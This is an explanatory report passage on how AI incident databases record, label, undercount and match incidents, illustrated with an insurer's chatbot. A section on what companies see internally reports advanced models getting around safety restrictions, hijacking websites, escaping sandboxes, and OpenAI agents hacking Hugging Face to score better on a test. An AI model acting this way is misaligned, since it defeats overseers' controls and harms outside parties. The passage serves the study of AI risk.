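Suppose a newspaper reports in March that the insurer's chatbot misled a customer about flood cover. The customer sues in June, and a court rules the following year. The AIID would record this as one incident with several reports, because Atherton and McGregor treat a lawsuit or a regulator's response as a later stage of the same event. AIM could record three incidents, because its software adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to end up as separate events. To catch duplicates, the software finds the ten existing summaries most similar to each new one and uses a language model to check whether any of them belong together.

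The AIID has fewer duplicates, but its records differ greatly in how much they cover. The 2026 batch that Atherton describes has separate records for two Florida families who received AI-generated pictures of their missing dogs from scammers. A single record covers more than 8,000 people whom Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned by mistake. Editors can also record a whole disinformation campaign as one incident and add a separate record for one of its videos if that video had its own victim or consequences.

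Repeated failures of the same system are hard to record as separate incidents. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed calling them "variants" of a known incident when the causes and harms are also similar. If the insurer's chatbot misled 300 customers about flood cover, the AIID might contain one incident and some variants instead of 300 incidents. Sometimes editors cannot separate the events at all. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) explains that reports of Tesla crashes often lack the technical details that would distinguish one crash from another. One record covers a US investigation that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents.

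Other incidents have no clear beginning or end. Paeth and colleagues cite the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody knows exactly when the algorithm became part of the process. Some children went into foster care, so it is also hard to say when the harm stopped. An editor could count the scandal as one incident or count each family separately. The AIID has a single record for it.

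The choice of unit can completely change a trend. Mengesha and colleagues searched both repositories for cases in which chatbots encouraged US users to harm themselves or failed to discourage them from doing so. The first four rows below count records or cases, and the last gives a language model's estimate of how many harmful conversations the AIID's records describe.

| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
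|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in AIM | 8 | 77 | about 10 times |
| Individual cases in AIM, without duplicates and general stories | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Matching records in the AIID | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Individual cases in the AIID | 2 | 6 | 3 times |
| Harmful conversations described in the AIID | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | at least 5,000 times |

Of the other six AIID records from 2025, three were about safety tests of chatbots and three were general accounts of the problem. Nearly all of the final row comes from two of the general accounts, one of them about OpenAI's figures on users who show signs of suicidal thoughts. Under the current AIID guide, published in October 2026, editors should leave out most test results and aggregate claims, but earlier records remain. The individual cases in both repositories suggest that the problem grew threefold from very small numbers, but a risk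 officer who relied on the raw AIM entries would think it had grown tenfold.

The counts also depend on what the AIID's editors have been working on. At least 15 of the 148 records added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo. Atherton had noticed reports of AI-generated videos around an election there and worked backwards through the local news to find more. Atherton warns that such clusters do not measure how often harm occurs in a country. The editors also add records of old events. In September 2026 they added a case that a local television station had reported in 2022, in which a Kansas police lieutenant had used licence-plate readers to follow his estranged wife. The number of incidents for any past year can therefore keep rising, and it can fall when editors merge records. Anyone who publishes a count should give the date they downloaded the data.

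### Labels for harm and cause

Researchers have added further labels to the AIID's records so that people can search and compare them. One set comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. CSET's *Adding Structure to AI Harm* separates tangible harm, which people can observe directly, from intangible harm, which they usually cannot. The flooded customer's financial loss is tangible, while a violation of her privacy would usually be intangible. CSET expects data on tangible harm to be more consistent because such harm is easier to detect.

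The Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) taxonomy focuses more on causes. For each incident, annotators record what the system was for, how it worked and what technical fault may have led to the harm. They mark each answer as known or potential, and save the passage from the news report that supports it. The AIID's Risk Checklists feature uses these labels to let people look up incidents by a system's goals, methods and possible failures. The taxonomy does not suit incidents in which the technology worked as intended, such as a deepfake made to deceive voters.

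When Paeth and colleagues described the two sets of labels, only 214 of the database's more than 750 incidents had CSET labels and 188 had GMF labels. Annotators also find the reports hard to interpret. In an early CSET exercise with 100 incidents, summarised by the AI Incident Database, annotators concluded that harm had occurred in 41 and that 15 were near misses, but they could not tell for the other 44. Better definitions and examples reduced disagreements between CSET's annotators but did not remove them, partly because people have different cultural and personal experiences. Paeth and colleagues do not report how often annotators disagreed.

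The AI Incident Tracker, run by researchers at MIT, instead uses a language model to label the whole database. The labels, described in the AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, cover who or what caused the harm, whether it was intentional, whether it happened before or after deployment, and which of seven broad risk domains it belongs to. The model also rates the severity of the harm. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* has 13 types of harm, including financial loss and psychological harm, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. "Negligible" also covers incidents with no reported harm of that type, so the ratings don't distinguish a small financial loss from none.

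According to MIT, the model agrees with a consensus of human experts about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. This is encouraging, but the comparison does not show how high either level of agreement is. If two experts often disagree about severity, a model with a similar level of agreement is often wrong too. Mengesha and colleagues got a similar result from their own model, which picks out the incidents that match a question. On the two questions they tested, its answers differed from people's by no more than people's differed from each other, but the researchers considered the test so small that it was only a sanity check.

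The labels are still useful for narrowing a search. MIT's *Incident Overview* classes about half of all incidents as intentional, and the most common purpose of the systems involved is making deepfake videos. The insurer is mainly worried about a chatbot that gives wrong advice by accident, so it can set many of these incidents aside. In CSET's early exercise, annotators judged only 4 of the 100 incidents to be deliberate or expected. The difference may come partly from how the question was asked, but it may also reflect a change in what the database contains. If so, total counts from different years are not directly comparable, because fraud makes up a larger share of the later incidents and software failures a smaller one.

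The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts AIM's reports into 14 groups, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and tracks each group's share of the coverage. These shares measure what journalists write about, which can change even if the frequency of harm does not. According to AIM's front page, incidents and hazards have fallen as a share of all AI news.

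### How editors handle uncertainty

The AIID's editors accept that some facts will never be known. Paeth and colleagues point out that saying an AI system caused a harm involves a claim about what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. They argue that aviation and cybersecurity keep incident records despite the same problem, and that it is better to record an incident and state the uncertainty openly than to leave it out.

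Atherton and McGregor ask editors to attribute disputed claims to their source and to explain difficult decisions in a note. If a source does not name the company that built a chatbot, editors should not guess that it was OpenAI just because ChatGPT is popular. If later reporting casts doubt on whether AI was involved, as can happen with a supposed deepfake, they should revise the record and may have to reclassify or remove it. An analyst who uses the records to estimate a probability would need to account for this uncertainty, for example by running the calculation with and without the disputed cases.

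### What the records usually leave out

Neither the AIID nor AIM has a field for exposure, meaning how many people used a system or how many conversations it held. This is the most important omission for the risk officer. Even the number of people harmed is often unknown.

Records often omit the system's version too. A record may list ChatGPT but not the underlying model or the instructions the company had given it. Paeth and colleagues note that an incident lasting months can involve several versions, each with different faults and safeguards. Older AIID records may not name the system at all, because editors are not required to add it later, so a search for the tag "chatbots" can miss older chatbot incidents.

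Records rarely describe safeguards in a form that an analyst can compare. The closest field is AIM's autonomy level, which indicates whether a person was involved in what the system did. But a language model infers the level from news articles, and the person may not have been there to prevent harm. In November 2026 AIM gave the label "human-in-the-loop" to a scam in Turkey in which the human was presumably one of the fraudsters, who used AI to imitate the owners of hacked WhatsApp accounts.

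The root cause recorded for an incident is usually a guess. MIT's *Incident View* lists possible causes for each incident, but a language model infers them from public reports. A report that a chatbot invented a flood policy seldom reveals whether the company gave the chatbot an outdated document or the chatbot misread the right one. The insurer could prevent the first fault by keeping its files up to date, so it needs to know which fault occurred to judge whether the incident is relevant.

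Incident repositories record costs only occasionally. The AIID has no standard field for losses, although one incident title includes a woman in Ontario's reported loss of $14,000 in a cryptocurrency scam. To estimate the average cost of an incident, an analyst would have to read the reports one by one, and many contain no figure.

Companies have more of this information than journalists do, but not all of it. Paeth and colleagues note that a company's logs may not record what the system did, and that someone may corrupt or destroy them. Customers can also adapt a general-purpose model or connect it to other software, so the developer may not know how the system was set up when it failed.

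### Specialised collections

Some collections, such as the Agent Incident Registry, cover a single kind of incident, which makes their records easier to compare. Paeth and colleagues mention the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, the Database of AI Litigation, and the AI Vulnerability Database, which lists weaknesses in AI systems whether or not they have caused harm. *AI Incident Database*, a set of slides from NIST, the US standards agency, counts about seven organisations that deal with AI or algorithmic incidents and about 16 that collect intelligence on security threats.

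Official records can be more complete. Mengesha and colleagues rank vehicle crash filings as the strongest type of evidence in their method, above anything an analyst could assemble from news reports. Customer-service chatbots have no equivalent filings. The litigation database may be the specialised collection most useful to the insurer, since court documents can contain details of losses and safeguards that a short news story leaves out.

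### Legal duties to report

A few laws require companies to report AI incidents to the authorities. The table follows the description by Mengesha and colleagues.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Does the law require publication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents, to national authorities | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | Serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office | No |
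| California's SB 53 | A handful of frontier AI developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | A handful of frontier AI developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | No |

As of December 2026, the EU and California have enacted their laws, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the EU's rules for high-risk systems, which would delay many of the reports under Article 73. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that, as of May 2026, required or even encouraged reports specifically about AI incidents.

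These laws will probably not add much to the public record. Reports under the EU act go to different authorities, and nobody has to combine or publish them. The act also covers a limited range of systems, and by the MIT tracker's labels, only 26 percent of the incidents in the AIID would fall into the act's high-risk category. A chatbot that answers questions about home insurance would probably fall outside it, so if the chatbot misled a customer about flood cover, the insurer would not have to report it under any of the four provisions.

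Members of the US Congress introduced a broader bill, H.R. 9333, in June 2026. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) describes the bill as defining terms from "hazard" to "misuse" and creating a path towards federal incident reporting, starting with voluntary measures. McGregor expects a difficult political fight, because a written account of harm can help people sue the company responsible. McGregor advises governments to begin with AI security incidents, since they already have systems for sharing information about security flaws.

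Australia may go further by creating an AI safety regulator that would require companies to report incidents quickly and could penalise those that broke its rules. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the regulator in November 2026, according to the OECD's monitor, after an OpenAI agent breached a health department website in June.

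## Which incidents the repositories miss

Few laws make companies publish what goes wrong with their AI systems, so most incidents become public only if a person notices the harm and tells someone. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and an entry in a repository. Someone has to detect the harm, attribute it to an AI system and make a record that survives. The record then has to reach a person who discloses it, the repository has to capture that person's report, and the report has to fall within its scope.

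### From a flooded house to a database entry

Suppose the insurer rejects the claim of the customer whose house flooded. She knows she has lost money, but the chat took place eight months ago, so she may have forgotten it and blame herself for misreading the policy. If she remembers the chat, the insurer may have deleted the transcript. If she kept a screenshot, she may accept a settlement that requires her to stay silent. If she goes to a local newspaper instead, the AIID's contributors may not read it. Even if one of them does, the article may not make clear that the insurer's online assistant was an AI system, and an editor would then leave the incident out of the database.

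The table shows how many of 10,000 incidents of this kind pass each of the six filters, and does the same for two other kinds that Mengesha and colleagues use as examples. In one, a US chatbot produces a shocking reply, which spreads on social media until the company issues a statement. In the other, a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country penalises people from certain postcodes. The pass rates are invented. Each rate applies only to the incidents that passed the filter above it, so multiplying the rates gives the share that the repository records.

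| Filter | Viral chatbot failure | Wrong advice about flood cover | Biased credit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 95%, leaving 9,500 | 90%, leaving 9,000 | 20%, leaving 2,000 |
| Attribution | 95%, leaving 9,025 | 40%, leaving 3,600 | 30%, leaving 600 |
| Recording | 95%, leaving 8,574 | 70%, leaving 2,520 | 50%, leaving 300 |
| Disclosure | 90%, leaving 7,716 | 10%, leaving 252 | 10%, leaving 30 |
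| Capture | 90%, leaving 6,945 | 40%, leaving 101 | 30%, leaving 9 |
| Scope | 95%, leaving 6,598 | 90%, leaving 91 | 80%, leaving 7 |
| **Recorded share** | **66%** | **0.9%** | **0.07%** |

Five of the six filters let through at least 40 percent of the flood cases, yet fewer than 1 percent of the cases reach the repository, just below the 1 to 10 percent assumed earlier in the insurer's calculation. A far smaller share of the credit-score cases reaches it, because a rejected applicant sees only the rejection. She cannot tell that people with the same income in other postcodes got loans, and in Mengesha and colleagues' example the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

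At these rates, a repository with 66 viral failures and one biased credit score would be consistent with about 100 actual viral failures and 1,400 actual biased credit scores. A bank risk officer who ranked dangers by the number of records would wrongly put viral failures first.

Because the rates multiply, raising the lowest rate can add the most entries. Raising the disclosure rate for flood cases from 10 to 20 percent would double the number of entries, while deciding scope correctly every time would add only 11 percent.

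Many incidents lie between the extremes. Mengesha and colleagues include in this middle group algorithmic bias cases that people take to court, incidents revealed by academic surveys, and terrorism-related incidents that governments keep quiet. Deliberate misuse is also hard to track because attackers don't announce which tools they use and failed attacks usually go unreported.

The scope filter can remove a whole kind of harm. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examined 499 incidents from the AIID and AIAAIC. Both repositories define an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC's definition also calls it "sudden". Li and colleagues point out that the repositories are therefore unlikely to include harms that build up over months or years, such as a gradual loss of critical thinking. Similarly, a copyright dispute may get an entry, but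 the slow decline in illustrators' earnings is unlikely to get one because it didn't happen on a particular date.

Widely publicised events can also be missing from the repositories. Japanese and US share prices plunged on 5 August 2024, and the International Monetary Fund has linked the plunge to algorithmic trading. Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok note in *Bubble, Bubble, AI’s Rumble* that the existing database of AI incidents does not include it. The problem was more likely attribution or scope, because journalists covered the plunge as a financial story and an editor might reasonably doubt whether trading software that follows fixed rules counts as AI. Detection and disclosure can hardly have failed, since the plunge was widely reported.

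### Gaps and distortions in the records

Nobody has a complete list of AI incidents to check the repositories against, so researchers have examined how the existing records came about, what they contain and how they compare with other sources.

The AIID depends heavily on what a few people read in the press. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed the 962 incidents it held in March 2025 and their 4,743 reports. A handful of people had submitted hundreds of reports each, while most had submitted one, and the most active submitters were current or former editors. Coverage was also uneven, ranging from 1 to 58 reports per incident.

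Companies add very little to these press accounts. The AIID's editors began tagging official responses from developers and deployers in 2023, hoping that companies would supply the technical details that journalists lack. Only 48 of the 962 incidents had a response, and the share among incidents added since the tagging began was 5.8 percent. Many incidents in which a large technology company had both built and deployed the system had few responses or none. Richards and colleagues contrast this with the first pedestrian death in a self-driving car crash, where official investigators published detailed findings and a researcher could identify 24 sources of risk. Richards and colleagues argue that, because press reports rarely go into such detail, the AIID is more useful for studying how companies, victims and lawmakers react.

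Analysts can also fail to find incidents that are in a repository. *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) searched AIM and the AIID for harm to workers. AIM has a label for affected workers, and a search for US entries from January 2023 to the start of August 2024 returned 600. The AIID had no such label, so Ledford downloaded all 721 incidents and searched the articles for seven terms. The terms matched 126 incidents, and Ledford judged 57 of them to be about harm to workers.

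All six incidents that matched the search term "scheduling" were relevant, but searching for that term alone would have missed the other 51 relevant incidents. "Compensation" matched 33 incidents, of which only 11 were relevant, partly because the word also appears in stories about payments to consumers. Ledford could not count relevant incidents that matched none of the seven terms.

AIM's 600 entries are not all incidents in which AI harmed workers, so they don't show that the AIID missed more than 500 such incidents. AIM labelled 35 percent of its entries as future threats, while Ledford excluded speculative harms from the AIID set. AIM also included harms to people who build AI, including engineers under pressure at work. Entertainment is probably over-represented, because the Hollywood strikes produced many articles about actors' likenesses and writers' jobs. Celebrities are much less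 likely to publicize a warehouse worker's problem with an unsafe robot.

Records about children also favour striking events. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,331 child-related incidents from three repositories: 1,143 from AIM, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. Two researchers labelled the harm in each incident. The most often recorded harm to an individual child was sexualisation, with 316 incidents, many involving fake nude images. Addiction or compulsive use had 79. Jiao and colleagues warn against reading these counts as a ranking of how common the harms are, because emotional dependence on a chatbot grows in private and rarely produces an event that anyone would report. They found no incidents of desensitisation or stigmatisation, which were also on their list of possible harms, but a company planning a tutoring chatbot can't conclude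 from this that those harms are unlikely.

*Whose Risks Count?* has the largest merged collection, with 9,001 incidents from the same three repositories as of early September 2026. Language models first removed AIM entries that involved no harm or no AI, then grouped records of the same incident. AIM records that matched an incident in the AIID or AIAAIC were merged into it. This left 2,872 incidents from the two human-edited repositories and 6,129 from AIM, so about two thirds of the merged collection appears to be missing from both the AIID and AIAAIC. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because the models were told to keep records separate when unsure, and any match they missed left a duplicate. The instruction was meant to avoid false matches, which erase incidents.

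None of these totals measures how many incidents AIM shares with the other two repositories. Jiao and colleagues removed duplicates before counting, and the 2,872 incidents in the larger collection include some that AIM also recorded and some that it did not. Mengesha and colleagues do not report the number of shared incidents either.

*Whose Risks Count?* then compares the incidents with what companies tell their investors. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. For 1,901 incidents, at least one company involved had filed a report both before and after the incident. In half of these, neither report disclosed that type of risk. Filings covered 67 percent of system failures, such as crashes and false information, but only 2 percent of harms to society at large, such as disinformation.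 Tesla had disclosed the relevant type of risk before 93 percent of its incidents, and Meta before 41 percent.

Companies themselves had reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, so their reports to investors are a poor place for the insurer to look for incidents that the press has missed. These reports also leave out most of the organisations involved. Of the 9,001 incidents, 6,771 involved no company registered with the commission. OpenAI, which was not registered, was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

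### What companies see internally

AI developers have records that outsiders never see. Mills (2026) reported in Axios in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which the two developers' most advanced models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. These included getting around safety restrictions, hijacking websites and escaping from sandboxes (closed environments for testing software). The information came from unnamed sources, who expected the total to grow. The AIID's incident numbers had reached only 1697 that month.

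Many of the tens of thousands of episodes took place in internal tests, including some in which staff deliberately tried to make the models misbehave. The total includes failed attempts, and most of the episodes had no known harmful effect outside the company. The AIID's editors would leave out almost all episodes of that kind, so the total is not a count of missing incidents. Some of the episodes could qualify as hazards under the OECD's definition.

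Tests can also affect systems outside the laboratory. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated through a message board and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to do better on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the most severe incident the company had seen. Other episodes involved real users, such as the leak of 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users. Mills does not say how many of the total occurred in tests and how many in real use, or how many caused harm. If the total were 30,000 and 1 percent had caused harm, that would mean 300 harmful incidents, a large number compared with the AIID's, while a share of 0.1 percent would mean 30.

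Developers also know how many tests they ran, so their internal records can provide incident rates, which repositories of press reports cannot. Mills cites Anthropic's finding that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5 percent of certain test runs. But Anthropic designed those tests to be impossible to complete without escaping, so the figure is not an estimate of how often the model would try to escape in ordinary use.

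In a year, the insurer's chatbot logs might contain 5,000 conversations that customers marked as unhelpful, a few hundred wrong answers about cover, and perhaps two that cost someone money. Another insurer would learn most from those two, but would have no way to find out about them.

### Why companies keep incidents to themselves

Companies do not share what they know mainly because they fear lawsuits, according to McGregor, who founded the AIID hoping that companies and governments would contribute their own records. In June 2026, eight years after starting work on it, McGregor wrote that this had not happened as hoped. A person suing for damages generally has to show that the company caused harm, and can demand to see the company's incident records through a process called discovery. Because those records describe harm in writing, the companies that best understand their failures have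 the strongest reason not to write them down.

Suppose the insurer discovers that its chatbot has misled 300 customers about flood cover. A frank memo about the cause would help its engineers fix the fault and other insurers avoid it, but the customers' lawyers would also ask for the memo to use against the insurer.

McGregor argues that recent court cases have made the issue more consequential. In March 2026 a US jury found Meta and Google liable in a social media addiction trial, a result that could affect about two thousand similar lawsuits. The chatbot company Character.AI has settled a case over a teenager's suicide. Courts are increasingly willing to treat software as a product that can be defective, and people have long been able to sue over defective products.

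Companies still collect user complaints, bug reports and lists of known flaws in their models, which serve some of the same purposes as incident records without using the word "harm". McGregor advises them to collect incidents internally too, and to have their own lawyers turn each one into an engineering requirement without increasing liability. The insurer's lawyers, for example, might tell its engineers to make the chatbot quote the exclusion clause whenever someone asks about floods. This would make the chatbot safer, but people outside the company would still have no description of the failure and nothing to count.

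McGregor's account is based on long experience of talking to companies, not on a measurement of what they withhold. The low number of official responses in the AIID and the 33 incidents that companies reported to investors are consistent with it, but both have other possible explanations. A company may consider a single incident too small to matter to investors, or may see no benefit in answering a volunteer database. Governments are also partly responsible, because they have never routinely collected records of harm from software as they do for drugs and aircraft.

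Liability can also expose incidents. A customer who sues creates a public court record, and the threat of a lawsuit gives her some influence over the insurer. For serious incidents, it is hard to know whether liability does more to expose or to conceal them, because companies have the most to lose from disclosing them and victims have the most reason to sue.

### Estimating the missing incidents from overlapping lists

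The overlap between two incomplete lists can be used to estimate how many items are missing from both. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate fish populations. They mark the fish they catch, release them, and check how many fish in the next catch have marks. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how many cases of a disease are missing from their registers.

Suppose one repository lists 60 harmful failures of customer-service chatbots, another lists 80, and 40 are on both lists. The first repository has caught 40 of the second one's 80, or half. If it catches half of all incidents and holds 60, there must be 120 in total. The general formula, known as the Lincoln-Petersen estimator, is

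$$N = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the sizes of the two lists and $m$ is the number of incidents on both. Together the two lists contain 100 different incidents, so the estimate implies that 20 are missing. Chance alone would give the total a 95 percent range of about 105 to 135.

The estimate is right only if being on one list does not make an incident more likely to be on the other. Two repositories that draw on the same newspapers break this condition. Suppose there were 1,200 incidents and newspapers covered 120 of them. The first repository lists half of the covered incidents, the second lists two thirds, and neither lists any of the rest. The lists would again have 60 and 80 entries with 40 in common, and the formula would again give 120. That is the correct number of covered incidents, but it leaves out the other 1,080. The 95 percent range would be just as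 narrow, and it would be misleading for the same reason.

Matching errors usually have the opposite effect and raise the estimate. If the analyst fails to match 10 of the 40 shared incidents, the overlap falls to 30 and the estimate rises to 160. *Whose Risks Count?* keeps records separate when a match is in doubt, which is sensible for avoiding lost incidents but would inflate a capture-recapture estimate.

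That collection shows how much the estimated total depends on the overlap between lists. The AIID and AIAAIC can be treated as one list of 2,872 incidents, and AIM as another with 6,129 plus however many it shares with them. The formula then gives a total of about 11,700 if the lists share 2,000 incidents, 20,500 if they share 1,000, and 38,000 if they share 500. The instructions for grouping the records are public, so another team could repeat the work and count the overlap. Since all three repositories rely mainly on the press, the result would still be closer to the number of incidents that journalists have covered than to the number that happened.

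With three or more lists, statisticians can estimate some of the dependence between them and correct for it, but they still have to assume something about the incidents missing from every list. No correction works if the lists are not really separate. *Whose Risks Count?* matched some records by a shared AIID identifier, which suggests that some entries elsewhere refer back to the AIID.

*The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) combines aviation accident records from many countries into one dataset. The project planned to compare this dataset with two worldwide collections and estimate how many accidents were missing from all three. It had to abandon this method because the dataset already contained both collections, so the overlap would have reflected only how the software had read the files. The published version does not estimate how many accidents went unrecorded by any authority.

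A literature search in December 2026 found no capture-recapture estimate of the number of AI incidents. The closest work, *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026), sets out six conditions for using the method to estimate how many actions of AI agents are missing from logs. It uses only synthetic data, and an action missing from a log is not necessarily an incident.

A better second list would not depend on the press. If it is a random sample of all incidents, the method works even when the repository is badly biased, because the share of sampled incidents that also appear in the repository is a direct estimate of the reporting probability. An auditor could in principle check a random sample of chatbot conversations at many companies, but, as with the insurer's own trial, the sample would probably contain none of the rare failures that matter most.

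### Multiplying by an assumed reporting rate

An analyst can simply assume a reporting probability, as in the insurer's earlier calculation. Assuming that one in 20 incidents is reported means multiplying the count by 20. This is quick and transparent, and others can easily repeat it with a different assumption.

The main weakness is that one multiplier cannot suit every kind of incident. Under the invented pass rates above, the right multiplier would be about 1.5 for viral chatbot failures, 110 for wrong advice about floods and 1,400 for biased credit scores. Suppose there were 100, 1,000 and 1,400 incidents of the three kinds, of which the repository recorded 66, 9 and 1. A multiplier of 33 would give almost exactly the right total of 2,500, but the parts would be badly wrong:

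| Kind of incident | Recorded | Estimate with a multiplier of 33 | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viral chatbot failure | 66 | 2,178 | 100 |
| Wrong advice about flood cover | 9 | 297 | 1,000 |
| Biased credit score | 1 | 33 | 1,400 |

An insurer that used this multiplier would set aside less than a third of the money it needed for claims about flood advice. Borrowing a multiplier from another field is even riskier. The 91 percent reporting rate for aircraft collisions with wildlife would imply a multiplier of 1.1, but a pilot usually notices a bird strike, while a customer may never find out that a chatbot misled her. A multiplier is most defensible when someone has measured it for the same kind of failure, in the same country and at about the same time, because the analyst then doesn't have to assume one.

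### Comparing one year with the next

Mengesha and colleagues prefer to use trends, but this works only if the repository catches the same share of incidents in both periods. That share can change when journalists become more interested in the subject. Suppose chatbots' answers cost people money in 1,000 incidents in the first year and 800 in the second, but the share that reaches the repository rises from 1 to 3 percent. The repository would record 10 incidents and then 24, so a risk officer would think the problem had more than doubled when it had shrunk by a fifth.

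There is good reason to think that such shifts happen with AI. AIID records about chatbots and self-harm rose sixfold, for example, while Mengesha and colleagues' separate estimate of the harm rose only about 1.7-fold, although the record counts were very small. Companies have also become much more willing to discuss AI risks. According to figures cited in *Whose Risks Count?*, 12 percent of the large US companies in the S&P 500 index named AI as a material risk in their annual reports in 2023, and 72 percent did in 2025. People who now think of AI as a source of risk are also more likely to blame it when something goes wrong, which raises the pass rate at the second filter.

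An analyst can test for such a shift if she has complete records for at least one kind of incident. US regulators require companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems, so she could calculate what share of those crashes appears in the AIID each year. If the share rose from 10 to 20 percent, crash records in the AIID would double even if the number of crashes stayed the same. A stable share for crashes would be only weak evidence that the share for chatbot incidents is also stable, because a crash leaves a damaged car and usually a police report, while bad advice about flood cover may leave only a transcript on the insurer's server.

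## Experiments in matching new systems to past incidents

Even when a relevant incident is in a repository, the insurer has to find it among thousands unrelated to its chatbot. Researchers have tried matching systems to incidents by product or company name, shared categories, text similarity, and the systems' purpose. The table uses invented records to show what each method might find and miss for the insurer.

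| Method | What it compares | Might find | Might miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | The company or model involved | A student who faked an essay with the same model | A different model that misled a bank's customers |
| Category | Labels such as "finance" or "chatbot" | A bank's chatbot that misquoted loan terms | A city's chatbot that misquoted housing rules |
| Text similarity | The wording of descriptions | A fraudster who claimed for flood damage with AI-made photos | An airline's chatbot that misquoted refund rules |
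| Intended use | Short statements of purpose | The airline's chatbot | A claims program that leaked customers' medical records |

### Names and categories

Searching by name works well for software flaws, because everyone who runs the same code has the same flaw. Kornilova and colleagues say their argument against searching by name covers only incidents that do not involve security. If attackers discovered how to make a certain model ignore its instructions, an insurer would be right to search for that model by name.

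Other incidents depend more on what people do with a model than on who made it. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares the description of an AI model with 649 incidents from the AIID. In one incident, people reportedly used Meta's Llama model to build chatbots for violent sexual role-play. The tool linked this incident to versions of Llama and also to text generators from other developers, such as falcon-7b and phi-2. A developer using phi-2 who searched only for that name would not have found the incident.

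Categories solve this problem but depend on accurate labels. Spot checks described by the AI Incident Database suggest that about 20 percent of the severity ratings its language model assigned differ from a person's by one or two points. In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a model to sort incidents into the four risk levels of the EU's AI Act, and it agreed with the experts' label only 54 percent of the time. Small errors also add up when a method compares many categories. If a product and an incident have eight labels each, and each label independently has a 95 percent chance of being right, the chance that all 16 are right is only 44 percent.

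A category match is also all or nothing. If "banking" and "insurance" are separate labels, a bank's chatbot is no closer to the insurer's by industry than a shoe shop's is. Embeddings allow degrees of similarity, but they are less reliable for comparing documents written for different purposes. A news report describes what went wrong, while a company's plan describes what the system should do, so the wording can differ even when the systems are nearly identical.

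### Comparing what systems are for

Trustible's method avoids this difference in wording by comparing statements of purpose instead of the original documents. For an incident, the language model writes the statement of purpose that someone might have written before the system went into use.

Suppose a newspaper reports that an airline's chatbot promised a passenger a refund that the airline refused to pay. The model might describe the chatbot as a system that "answers passengers' questions about bookings and refunds by text chat". An insurer's description of its own chatbot, "answers policyholders' questions about cover and claims by text chat", is much closer to that sentence than to the newspaper's account of an angry passenger and a court case. Search engines use a similar technique called Hypothetical Document Embeddings, in which a model writes a plausible answer to a question and the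 software looks for documents that resemble it.

In an example from Kornilova and colleagues, a code-completion tool reproduced code without a licence. This incident can be matched to a different tool that a company plans to use, provided that it also suggests code to programmers as they type. The method can work even though companies often keep the details of their systems confidential, because it uses a one-sentence purpose that reveals little. Previously, people worked out the goals of the systems in AIID incidents by hand, which was slow and involved guesswork.

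If a report does not explain why a company installed a system, the language model will still produce a confident statement of purpose, and a wrong guess leads to wrong matches. Kornilova and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Their article gives no test results, so the case for the method rests on its reasoning and examples.

The argument that intended use is the most revealing thing to compare is doubtful as a general rule. In an example from Tang and colleagues, RiskLens matched a digital wallet that stores receipts with an incident in which users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with fictional characters, could see other people's private conversations. GPT-4o rated this incident more relevant than the one a plain text comparison had suggested, which concerned an image generator's training data. The wallet and Character.AI have very different purposes, so a comparison of purposes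 would probably have ranked the incident low, but both hold information that users expect to stay private. The insurer could run two searches, one for systems with a similar purpose and one for systems that hold similar data.

### Linking reports of the same event

Researchers have much better test results for the easier task of deciding whether two articles describe the same event. Editors have already grouped the AIID's articles by incident, so researchers can check their results against those groupings.

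*Using AI to Connect AI Incidents* (Broce, Olson and Scott-Hakanson, 2022) describes an early tool that three students built for the AIID. It represents each incident by the average embedding of its reports and finds the incidents closest to a new article. When the students removed a report from the database and used the tool to match it to its incident, the tool was right about 94 percent of the time. Editors used it to spot articles about incidents already in the database. It gave odd results for texts of only a few sentences, and it seemed less likely to find incidents with few reports. Both weaknesses would matter to the insurer, because it might enter only a short description, and its most useful precedent might be an incident covered by a single local news story.

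*Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on 815 incidents with 3,805 reports. It set aside 475 cases for testing and measured how often the correct incident appeared among each method's first three suggestions.

| Method | Correct incident in the first three |
|---|---|
| Standard keyword ranking | 58% |
| Keyword ranking with extra search terms from a language model | 70% |
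| Best embedding model, titles only | 77% |
| Best embedding model, titles and descriptions | 98% |

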